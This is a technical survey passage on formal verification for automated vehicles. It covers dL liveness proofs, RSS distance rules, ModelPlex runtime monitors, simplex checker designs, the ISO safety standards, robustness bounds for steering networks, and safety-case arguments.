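A car that never moves satisfies the safety property in the braking example, and so does a controller that brakes whenever it can. To exclude such designs, engineers add a liveness requirement, for example that the car can reach its next waypoint.

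*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proved both safety and liveness for the robot model that Ishii later adapted to Autoware. The safety theorem is that the robot obeys the speed limits whenever it is close to the waypoint. The liveness theorem combines the two notations of dL. After every possible run so far, if the robot is still moving and the waypoint is still ahead, at least one continuation reaches the waypoint at a permitted speed.

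The liveness proof has two stages. In the first, the robot speeds up or slows down until it is within the speed limits, and the gap between its speed and the limit shrinks throughout. In the second, it holds its speed while its distance from the waypoint shrinks. The liveness proof took 589 manual steps, compared with 279 for the safety proof.

However, the theorem only guarantees that the robot *can* arrive. A planner that always brakes would stay within the proved limits and never get there. Guaranteeing that the car *will* arrive requires a proof about the planner and assumptions about traffic. If a broken-down lorry permanently blocks the only lane, no safe controller can reach the destination. This is why Bohrer and colleagues chose waypoints instead of obstacle avoidance, for which they consider liveness difficult even to state.

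Another way to rule out needless caution is to prove that the required gap is as small as possible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) does this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye uses for its self-driving cars. The paper proves that a following car never hits the car ahead if it keeps the RSS distance and responds as the rules require, and that with any smaller gap, some permitted behaviour of the two cars ends in a collision.

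A specification can also protect the wrong people, or too few of them. For example, an automated car might be travelling at 20 m/s with another car 15 metres behind when a traffic light 60 metres ahead turns red. The automated car could stop before the light by braking at 4 m/s², but it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. That driver needs 45 metres to stop but has only 40, so the cars collide. The automated car still satisfied its specification because it never passed the light. If it had braked at 4 m/s², the driver behind could have stopped in time.

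Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for this crash. According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), RSS is designed to prevent only accidents for which the car would be blamed. ISO 26262 addresses injury rather than blame, so a hazard analysis should treat unnecessary hard braking as a separate hazardous event.

Adding the car behind to the specification creates a new conflict. Prebet and colleagues prove one theorem for a car ahead and another for a car behind, but the two theorems use opposite fallbacks, so neither applies to a car with close neighbours on both sides.

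A prover cannot identify missing requirements, so human reviewers must look for them. Reviewers can ask which absurd controllers would satisfy the specification, such as one that never moves or one that always brakes as hard as possible. They still have to recognise that such behaviour is absurd and decide how much risk to the driver behind is acceptable to protect a pedestrian in front.

### When the road differs from the model

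As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses, a proof about a model implies the safety of the real system only as far as the model is adequate. In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate for one more cycle if at least 36.0 metres remain. If it does so at exactly that distance and then brakes, small errors in the model have large effects:

| Model | Reality | Speed at the obstacle |
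|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 0 |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road | 11.7 m/s |
| Brakes respond at once | Brakes respond after 0.3 seconds | 8.5 m/s |

Assumptions about people can fail in the same way. Suppose a model limits pedestrians to 2 m/s. Under that limit, a child standing 4 metres from the car's path needs at least 2 seconds to reach it. A 4.5-metre car travelling at 10 m/s, with its front 8 metres from the crossing point, clears that point in 1.25 seconds, so continuing is safe under the model. But a child who runs at 5 m/s reaches the crossing point after 0.8 seconds, at the same moment as the front of the car.

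The model may also not match the software. In their highway study, Prebet and colleagues found that the command "brake" always slows a moving car in the written specification, but lowers the target speed by 5 m/s in the simulator's default configuration. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore accelerate to 15 m/s in response to "brake".

### Checking the model while the car drives

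ModelPlex is a method for detecting at run time when a car's measurements don't fit the proved model. It derives a condition from the model, and the car checks its measurements against this condition in every cycle.

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain why two more obvious checks are inadequate. If the car monitors the safety property itself, the alarm comes when it has already hit the obstacle. If it monitors the invariant, the alarm comes when it may no longer be able to stop. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model allows the step that the car has just taken. With *x* for the values before the step and *x*⁺ for those after it, the condition is

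⟨α⟩ (*x* = *x*⁺)

which means that at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. A car cannot evaluate this formula quickly, because α contains choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore transforms it in advance into ordinary arithmetic and proves that the result is correct.

The braking example would result in two checks. One is a controller monitor, which lets a command reach the brakes or the motor only if the proved controller allows it in that situation.

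At the start of the next cycle, a model monitor compares the measurements with the predicted motion. If the last cycle took *t* seconds, the monitor checks that *t* ≤ ε, that *v*⁺ = *v* + *at* and *x*⁺ = *x* + *vt* + *at*²/2, and that the obstacle has not moved.

A car that brakes for 0.1 seconds from 20.2 m/s should slow to 19.6 m/s, but on the wet road it only slows to 19.8 m/s. Real measurements never match predictions exactly, so the monitor needs a tolerance. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors cannot fully observe. If the speed tolerance is 0.3 m/s, the monitor will not detect the lack of grip in the first cycle. It cannot detect it earlier either, because a car cruising at constant speed moves the same way on wet and dry roads.

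### What the car can still do

The consequences depend on which check fails. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the car replaces it with a fallback that has been proved safe, such as full braking. The model still describes the car correctly, so the safety theorem applies.

If the model monitor's check fails, the car also switches to the fallback, but the theorem no longer guarantees that this will work. On the wet road, braking is still the best response, even though the car may not stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer can restore a guarantee only if the difference between model and reality has a known bound. They add a prediction monitor, which checks whether any deviation within that bound could break the invariant before the next cycle. If so, the car switches to the fallback in advance.

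This monitor checks only one cycle ahead, so the model itself must account for lasting poor grip. Lowering the guaranteed braking rate from 6 to 4 m/s² raises the required distance at 20 m/s from 36.0 to 53.0 metres. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a less conservative approach, in which the proof leaves such bounds unspecified and the car estimates them from measurements, with a small permitted probability of failure. For friction, the car would still need to estimate grip from measurements taken before it has to brake hard.

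Full braking is also a crude fallback on a busy road. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops a logic for proving the safety of designs that degrade in steps, so that a car can continue under the stricter rules of another operational design domain (ODD). The paper tests one such design in a scenario where the car pulls over.

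A monitor cannot make up for a proof that holds for the wrong reason. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that, for the controller that ignores braking distance, the monitor raises the alarm only after the car has accelerated unsafely. The car is then 10 centimetres from an obstacle that was expected to move but has not, and would have to brake at 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

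### Tests on simulated and real vehicles

The checks are quick to generate and take little computation to run. Mitsch and Platzer generated a controller monitor for the cruise controller by Loos and colleagues in 3.3 seconds. The monitor has 78 arithmetic and logical operators, which a car's processor can evaluate easily. However, Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank rather than the cruise controller.

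Strauss and Mitsch simulated a car whose faulty controller kept accelerating for one cycle too long behind another car. The monitor raised an alarm in that cycle, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision. It also identified the violated condition, so engineers would know where to look for the fault.

The VeriPhy tool compiles the monitor and the fallback to machine code along with a proof. Its first trial used a small real robot, which started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove at up to 25 centimetres per second. When a deliberately faulty controller sped the robot up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres away and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres from the obstacle.

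Bohrer and colleagues then used VeriPhy on a more realistic simulated car. They drove it around three courses with several automatic controllers and, for comparison, with amateur human drivers. The model allowed a deviation of one metre from the planned path. These are some of the results:

| Course | Driver | Average speed | Commands rejected | Motion outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turns | Slow controller | 3.95 m/s | 1.0% | 3.95% |
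| Medium turns | Slow controller | 6.32 m/s | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Medium turns | Fast controller | 12.6 m/s | 0.19% | 14% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.92 m/s | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Wide curves | Slow controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.29% | 48% |

There were no safety violations, and the car completed every course except when the crudest controller drove the wide curves. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the two slower courses. At motorway speed, however, the car's motion did not fit the model in about two thirds of the checks, so the absence of violations there is ordinary test evidence from a few simulated drives. A wider tolerance would reduce the number of failed checks, but the planner would then have to keep a wider strip of road clear.

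Prebet and colleagues encountered the same problem. They used ModelPlex to restrict a neural controller to safe actions, but the restriction applied only when the surroundings behaved as modelled. The simulator deviated from the model so often that the restriction would have been inactive most of the time, so they reduced the model monitor to checking that the current state satisfies the invariant. This kept the restriction active, but the monitor no longer detects every departure from the modelled motion.

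### What to prove again after a change

Bohrer and colleagues consider it impractical to re-verify the control code after every change. A monitor avoids much of this work because the proof covers every planner whose commands pass the monitor, so a new planner needs no new proof. It still needs new tests, because it may trigger the fallback more often, and frequent hard braking is itself a hazard.

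Changes to the car often require only new numbers in the monitor, and the engineers have to justify those numbers. A software update can change them without changing the braking code. For example, if another task on the same processor lengthens the cycle from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, the required distance at 20 m/s rises from 36.0 to 38.7 metres.

If engineers change the control law itself, they can prove that the new version refines the old model, meaning it can reach only states the old model could reach. The safety theorem then holds for the new version too. Strauss and Mitsch did this for a controller that always chooses the highest permitted acceleration, and Prebet and colleagues did it for one that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating.

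An extension of the ODD may need anything from a new number to a new theorem. Adding wet roads to the braking example changes only the braking rate. Adding narrow roads with oncoming traffic changes the problem. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and react within one second, the RSS rules give these distances:

| Situation | Who has to brake | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
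| Following a car that can brake at 8 m/s² | The follower, at 6 m/s² or more | 36 metres |
| Approaching an oncoming car | Both cars, at 6 m/s² or more | 123 metres |

Strauss and Mitsch needed a separate invariant and theorem for oncoming traffic. The sensors need more than three times the range, and the proof assumes that the oncoming driver also brakes. The engineers therefore have to revise the hazard analysis and find evidence for the new assumption. Sideways movement would need another proof, which they left for future work because their invariants do not easily extend to it.

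The team should also repeat the checks for vacuous proofs after any change to the assumptions. When a proof fails after an update, the quickest way to make it succeed is often to add an assumption, but that assumption may exclude the situation in which the updated controller is wrong.

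## What can be proved when perception and planning are learned?

The proofs about braking assume that the software has the obstacle's correct position. In most automated driving systems (ADS), a neural network supplies this information, and a network may also plan the path or steer the car. A neural network calculates its output using thousands to billions of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts until the network reproduces a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the network follows, so a code verifier has no specification to check it against. Engineers can still prove useful things about such a car by adding a small checker with proved rules or by proving limited properties of the network.

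### Why a missed pedestrian may involve no fault

Suppose a person carries a mattress across a road at dusk, and the perception network classifies the shape as background. The camera and processor work correctly, and the program runs the network exactly as trained. The network also meets its requirement to detect 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of test images. The car may hit the person, but there is no malfunction under ISO 26262 because everything met its specification.

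ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers this case because, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains, it deals with whether the intended function is itself safe. The same accident can fall under different standards, depending on its cause:

| Why the car missed the pedestrian | Most relevant standard |
|---|---|
| A cosmic ray changed one of the network's stored weights | ISO 26262 |
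| A programming error passed an old camera image to the network | ISO 26262 |
| The camera could not distinguish a dark coat from a dark road | ISO 21448 |
| The training images showed too few people carrying large objects | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |

### How the newer standards divide the work

ISO 21448 provides a framework for arguing that such weaknesses do not create unreasonable risk. Salako and Muhammad note that it calls for measures during design, verification and validation, and after the cars are on the road. Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. But according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

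ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate outputs or systematic errors of the vehicle's AI. It concentrates on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep networks. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, shows how a team can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models and ISO 26262 to the rest of the design.

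Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI from several sources. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses discovered during operation and a definition of the possible inputs among them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. The paper argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Anyone trying to prove that the component meets its target would face the same problem.

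ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), covers the complete ADS. It gives guidance on design, verification, validation and the period after deployment for Level 3 and for Level 4, where the car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain (ODD). *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the overarching document that connects the other three. ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change, since ISO marked the first for revision in December 2025 and the second in February 2026.

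None of these accounts mentions a requirement for formal proof. The measures that *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment* attributes to ISO/PAS 8800 are redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data). A general series of standards on the robustness of neural networks does cover formal methods. Its second part, listed in the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), is a methodology for using them. A car company can cite that document when it uses a proof about a network as evidence, but it has to explain for itself how the proof supports the safety of the car.

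### Proving a checker and leaving the planner unproved

Engineers can avoid proving anything about a learned planner if a simpler program can always overrule it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the usual design, known as the simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- The planner proposes how to drive. It can be a neural network of any size.
- The checker decides in every cycle whether the planner may stay in control.
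- The fallback controller follows a simple strategy, such as braking in lane.

The checker only has to ensure that the fallback could still keep the car safe after the planner's proposal is carried out, without assessing whether the proposal is good. If another cycle under the planner might leave the fallback unable to keep the car safe, the checker hands control to the fallback, then returns it to the planner when the car has regained enough room.

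The safety proof has the same form as the one for the Zenseact controller. Its invariant is that the fallback can still keep the car safe, and no step depends on how the planner works.

### Which part carries the ASIL

Suppose the hazard analysis assigns ASIL D to the safety goal of avoiding collisions. Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets engineers decompose an ASIL D requirement in three ways:

| One element | The other element |
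|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM |

The last row suits a learned planner, with ASIL D assigned to the checker and the fallback, and QM to the planner. ISO 26262 then still recommends formal verification for the checker and fallback, where it is most needed, whereas a split into two ASIL B channels would remove the recommendation. The switch that selects between planner and fallback also needs ASIL D, because a fault there could send a rejected planner command to the brakes.

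*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this kind of argument for a monitor built from formal specifications. If the AI component violates a specification, the monitor detects the failure and brings the system to a safe state, even when the component gives no error message. The monitor cannot detect failures that its specifications don't cover, so the high rating does not make up for a missing rule.

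Decomposition is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. A fault in the planner must not spread to the checker, for example by overwriting its memory, and no single cause, such as a failed power supply or an error in a shared library, may disable both. If the two programs share a computer, it must keep them apart. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) calls for strict isolation in space and time on such shared hardware. Isolation in space protects each program's memory, and isolation in time guarantees the checker its share of the processor even when the planner is stuck in a long calculation. Without isolation in time, the checker could run too late for its proof to apply.

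### A distance rule for the checker

The checker needs a rule that it can evaluate from current measurements. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced in 2017, provides such rules. Hasuo describes each rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition is a formula about present positions and speeds, and the proper response is a strategy guaranteed to avoid a collision if the condition holds when the car begins it. In the simplex architecture, the checker evaluates the condition and the fallback carries out the response.

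No rule can protect a car from everything other road users might do. If vehicles close in on it from all sides, it cannot escape. RSS therefore assumes that other road users also follow some principles of responsible driving, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor. Anyone who breaks a principle is responsible for the resulting crash.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the gap must exceed

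*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car responds within ρ seconds, accelerates at no more than *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at *b*<sub>r</sub>. The front car brakes at no more than *b*<sub>f</sub>.

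Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 3 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car before it responds | 20 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5²/2 | 10.4 |
| Rear car while braking from 21.5 m/s | 21.5²/(2 × 4) | + 57.8 |
| Front car while braking | 20²/(2 × 8) | − 25.0 |
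| Required gap | | 43.2 |

The resulting gap is a little over two seconds of driving, and more than half of it comes from the assumption that the rear car brakes gently. Hasuo calls *b*<sub>r</sub> the maximum comfortable braking rate, because the rule is meant to avoid emergency stops. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², 14.3 metres would be enough. Slowing the response time to one second would raise the original gap to 62.6 metres.

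Hasuo's proof begins with the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and the front car brakes as hard as it can from the start. The rear car's speed relative to the front car then rises until the front car stops, because the front car always brakes harder. The gap may widen at first, but once it begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or the end, and the formula ensures it is positive at both. This argument fails for a car that follows a lorry with weaker brakes, as in the example that Rizaldi and colleagues treated separately.

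The formula matches the one that Loos and colleagues proved for cruise control, apart from the names of the constants. RSS adds a method for writing such rules for other situations, but each situation needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo concedes that the number of situations is huge. If no rule applies, the suggested design lets the planner run unchecked, so the theorem covers only situations that have a rule.

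Applying the wrong safety rule can be as harmful as applying none. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which a simulated car drove dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS library supervised it. They attribute this to the library essentially applying the rule for following another car.

### Proofs for pulling over and crossing traffic

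A car that only avoids collisions may never reach a place where it can stop. Suppose it has to pull over to the hard shoulder because of a failure, but other cars occupy the lane in between. Under the basic RSS rules, it keeps its distance, finds no gap and drives on. The National Institute of Informatics' *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022) uses this example to introduce goal-aware RSS, whose rules also cover reaching a goal. Under these rules, the car can accelerate to pass the others or brake to let them go by, as part of a plan that ends on the shoulder.

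Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, developed the logic for these proofs. It extends the classic method for reasoning about programs to continuous motion. A statement in the logic has the form

{*A*} α {*B*} : *S*

and means that if *A* holds at the start, the manoeuvre α comes to an end, *B* holds when it does, and *S* holds throughout. For pulling over, *B* is that the car stands at the chosen place on the shoulder, and *S* is that it keeps a safe distance from the others.

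The proof works backwards, as in the verification of C code. The last stage is braking to a stop on the shoulder, which requires the car to enter that lane with enough road left. This requirement becomes the goal of the lane change before it, and so on back to the start. The result is the condition *A* that the checker has to test. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the pull-over design in Event-B, a method that develops a system from an abstract description in proved steps. The institute estimates that its workflow yields the rules for a complex scenario in a few weeks.

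The goal-aware rule assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed, which real drivers do not. Eberhart and colleagues therefore put the basic distance rule underneath it as a second fallback and proved two guarantees for the combination:

| If the other cars | the car under control |
|---|---|
| keep a constant speed | reaches the stopping place and keeps its distance |
| change speed but do not run into it from behind | does not hit a car ahead, but may miss the stopping place |

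A design that switches back and forth could do so forever, like the supervisor with the loose sensor connector. Eberhart and colleagues rule this out by limiting the number of switches or the time during which control may return. Their proof is less automated than one in KeYmaera X because they justify a central step of the second guarantee with an argument outside the rules of their logic.

They also simulated the design with an experimental planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the automated car reached the shoulder in every run in which the other cars did not brake. In one run, a car braked briefly just as the automated car was accelerating to merge. The distance rule took over, and once the braking ended, the goal-aware rule resumed its plan and the automated car merged in front of another car. When the braking lasted longer, the goal-aware rule changed the plan and the automated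 car merged behind that other car instead. The proof did not guarantee success in either case.

Intersections are harder because each car's best action depends on what the other does. Haydon and colleagues studied a car that turns across the path of an oncoming one. They described each car separately, fixed the response as braking hard, and used a program to compute the condition under which this response is safe. This took a couple of minutes and some simple hints from the program's users.

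They tested the condition on 2,916 combinations of positions and speeds, each with eight different behaviours of the oncoming car, which makes 23,328 simulations:

| | No collision in any of the eight runs | At least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Condition satisfied | 2,296 | 0 |
| Condition violated | 62 | 558 |

The zero only confirms the theorem, because the simulator followed the same assumptions as the proof, such as that the oncoming driver brakes on seeing the car in the intersection. The number 62 is more informative. Only 10 per cent of the checker's interventions would have been unnecessary, so the proved rule is not much stricter than it has to be. Some of the dangerous combinations led to a collision under only a few of the eight behaviours. A tester could easily miss these, but the condition excluded them all.

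### When the checker relies on the same perception

The theorems are about the actual positions of other cars, but the checker receives only what the sensors and networks report. If the perception network misses a person carrying a mattress, the planner proposes to drive on, and the checker approves because its input shows nothing in the way. This is the most serious objection to the design, since perception failures are what make learned systems hard to trust.

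An assessor could accept the decomposition under ISO 26262 even if the planner and checker share a blind spot, because no fault can disable both and a shared blind spot is not a fault. The blind spot has to be found through the analysis under ISO 21448.

One way to handle measurement errors is to add a margin to the required gap. In the example with the 43.2-metre gap, if the measured distance can be wrong by 2 metres and the front car's measured speed by 1 m/s, the front car could be 2 metres closer than it appears and travelling at only 19 m/s, which makes its braking distance 2.4 metres shorter. A required gap of 47.6 metres covers both errors. Hasuo cites work that makes RSS rules tolerant of uncertainty in this way. However, the method needs a reliable limit on the error, and it doesn't help when perception misses an object entirely.

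Another option is to give the checker its own source of information. The planner may need to know whether an object is a cyclist or a pushchair, but knowing that something solid is there is often enough for braking. A radar or laser scanner can detect this without a learned classifier. Hasuo mentions a proposal to look for contradictions between different kinds of sensor. Two kinds of sensor are less likely to miss the same object, but they are not fully independent, because heavy rain or thick fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at once.

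A network can also output a confidence score, so that the car slows down when the score is low. This helps only if the score is low when the network is wrong, and networks sometimes make errors with high confidence scores.

More cautious perception also makes the checker intervene unnecessarily more often. Salako and Muhammad point out that these false alarms are difficult to count. If the checker brakes and no collision follows, the braking may or may not have been necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without it. These measures make an undetected obstacle less likely, but the remaining probability has to be estimated statistically because it cannot be derived from a proof about the checker.

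### Calculating what a network can do

Engineers can analyse the network directly instead of building around it. Because its weights are known, a program can calculate bounds on its output that hold for a whole set of inputs. This method, called bound propagation, resembles abstract interpretation of ordinary code.

A tiny network shows how it works. Let the input *s* be the strength of fog, from 0 to 1. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their result would be negative, known as ReLUs. Suppose the network has two of them and adds their outputs:

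*y* = max(0, 2*s* − 1) + max(0, 1 − *s*)

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, since *y* stays between 0.5 and 1. Splitting the input into four equal pieces and treating each one separately narrows the calculated range to 0.25–1.25. The calculated range can be wider than the true range but never narrower, so if it stays within a safe limit, *y* stays within that limit for every strength of fog.

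Testing can also miss the effect of fog in this example. The output is 1 both without fog and in full fog, so testing only those two conditions finds no effect, even though the largest change occurs at *s* = 0.5.

Choosing which inputs to verify is the difficult part. Researchers often let every pixel of an image vary independently by a small amount because this is mathematically convenient, but a set large enough to contain a night-time view also contains images that no camera could produce. In a September 2026 study, Ghalan and colleagues instead used a driving simulator to render pairs of images, each showing the same view in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. The set to verify consists of all blends of the two images, so the strength of the disturbance is a single number. They had first tried a formula for fog, which produced realistic images but made the networks react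 far more strongly than the simulator's own fog did.

### The steering experiment

Ghalan and colleagues trained four networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Two drove on a simulated highway and two on an urban main road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and the other on all four conditions. The networks are small, because the cost of the calculation grows with size:

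| Road | Training images | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 |
| Highway | All four conditions | 15,456 |
| Urban road | Clear only | 50,944 |
| Urban road | All four conditions | 101,888 |

The car drove at a constant 20 mph (8.9 m/s), and the network controlled only the steering. When centred in its lane, the car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side. To convert this margin into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues calculated how far a constant steering error would carry the car sideways in 1.85 seconds, a time they chose to fit the highway drives and reused for the urban road. The limit is 0.84 degrees. At 20 m/s, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.17 degrees.

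The verifier then compared the steering for each disturbed image with the steering for the clear image from the same place. It averaged the differences along the route, because a brief error to the left can cancel one to the right. A case counts as proved if the average stays within the limit for every combination of disturbance strengths along the road, even if the fog changes from one place to the next.

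There were 16 cases. Ghalan and colleagues proved nine of them, but in four of those the condition was clear weather, so the verifier compared each image with itself. That leaves five proofs in twelve meaningful cases:

| Road | Training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Highway | All four conditions | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |
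| Urban road | Clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Urban road | All four conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved, stayed in lane |

Attempting the proof took a few minutes per case on one graphics processor, about as long as a drive in the simulator, but the proof covers every strength instead of just one. The proof and the drive gave the same result in ten of the twelve cases, and no network with a proof left its lane.

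The two disagreements are not verifier errors. For the urban network trained on all conditions, the verifier found patterns of fog and darkness, varying in strength from place to place, that push the average steering about 20 per cent beyond the limit. The simulated drives never included such a pattern because the simulator applies each condition at the same strength everywhere. Patchy fog on a real road might be closer to these patterns.

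### Why the bound is not a proof of safe driving

The urban network trained on clear images had an average steering error of 69 per cent of the limit in full fog and 37 per cent in full low sun. The error peaked at intermediate strengths, reaching 101 per cent in fog and 187 per cent in low sun. The network left the lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the intermediate strengths explain these failures, and that a check at full strength alone would have approved the network for both conditions.

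The first conclusion is right, but the explanation is doubtful. In the failed laps, the car left its lane at full strength, even though the calculated steering error at that strength was within the limit. Keeping the error within the limit therefore does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. In these two cases, the verifier could not produce a proof because of a different strength from the one in the failed laps.

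A likely reason is that the verifier examined images from fixed places along the route. Once a car drifts 30 centimetres to the side, its camera shows a view that is not among those images, and the network's response can increase the drift. A proof of safe driving would have to cover this loop from steering to motion to the next image, as KeYmaera X proofs do for braking, so it would need a mathematical model of what the camera shows from every position.

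The change in the proof is also measured from the network's own steering in clear weather, which may be wrong. The urban network trained on all conditions has a proof for low sun, yet in that test it drifted 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane, which is the whole margin. It had already drifted 1.30 feet in clear weather. For a network that detects pedestrians, the equivalent proof could show that fog does not change the output. If the network misses the person with the mattress in the clear image, that proof would mean it also misses them in fog.

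Blending two images does not accurately reproduce intermediate weather. Suppose a distant lane marking keeps 10 per cent of its contrast in full fog. In an equal blend of the clear and foggy images it keeps 55 per cent, but in real fog of half the density it would keep only about 32 per cent. Nearby markings fade by different proportions, so no single blend matches the thinner fog at every distance. The study omits rain because the simulator renders it with random variation, which two images cannot capture.

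Ghalan and colleagues state that their certificates do not approve a vehicle for the road and can form only one part of a safety case. The experiment had no other traffic, and a proof for one road did not carry over to the other. Still, bounds of this kind could support the robustness claims expected under ISO/PAS 8800, and they could help a checker. If a network estimated the distance to the car ahead, a proved limit on how far fog can shift the estimate would contribute to the margin in the RSS formula. Engineers would still need evidence that the estimate is accurate in clear weather and that the network detects the car at all.

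## How does a proof become part of a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that ISO 26262 requires one. A proof cannot replace the safety case, because a theorem about a controller contains no accident rates. The safety case has to connect the theorem to the risk on the road and provide evidence for everything the theorem assumes.

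### Goal structuring notation

Engineers often draw the argument in goal structuring notation (GSN), a standardised type of diagram. A broad claim stands at the top, and arrows lead down through more specific claims to the evidence. A diagram for the brake monitor could contain these elements:

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The monitor requests the backup path in time |
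| Strategy | The way smaller goals support a larger one | Argue separately about logic and running time |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The GNATprove report on the monitor's contract |
| Context | Information that explains a claim | A message is due every 10 milliseconds |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument uses without supporting it | The count starts at zero |

A solid arrowhead points to support, and a hollow one points to context or an assumption. A diamond marks a goal that nobody has developed yet. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

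A well-organised GSN diagram can still contain a weak argument. Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, object that GSN shows how an argument is arranged but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Teams also sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

### From accident rates to a single encounter

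In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) work through a safety argument for a car that may meet pedestrians. They start from a risk norm, which is the shortest acceptable mean time between accidents of a given severity. They measure severity by impact speed and set the norms using Swedish injury data and an estimate of hours driven. For impacts at 10 to 20 km/h, the norm is 1,000,000 hours.

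The norm has to become a requirement on each encounter, so the next number is how often encounters happen. Krook and colleagues assume that a car on urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h meets a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours. The share of encounters that may end in such an impact is therefore

10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1%

In a million hours on these roads, the car meets 100 pedestrians and may hit one of them at 10 to 20 km/h. The same division gives very different limits elsewhere:

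| Road | Hours between encounters | Limit for impacts at 10–20 km/h | Limit for impacts above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 50 km/h | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Urban, 70 km/h | 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Highway, 100 km/h | 10,000,000 | None | 1% |

Pedestrians are so rare on the highway that the car would meet the norm for slow impacts even if every encounter ended in a slow impact. The stricter norms for fast impacts still apply.

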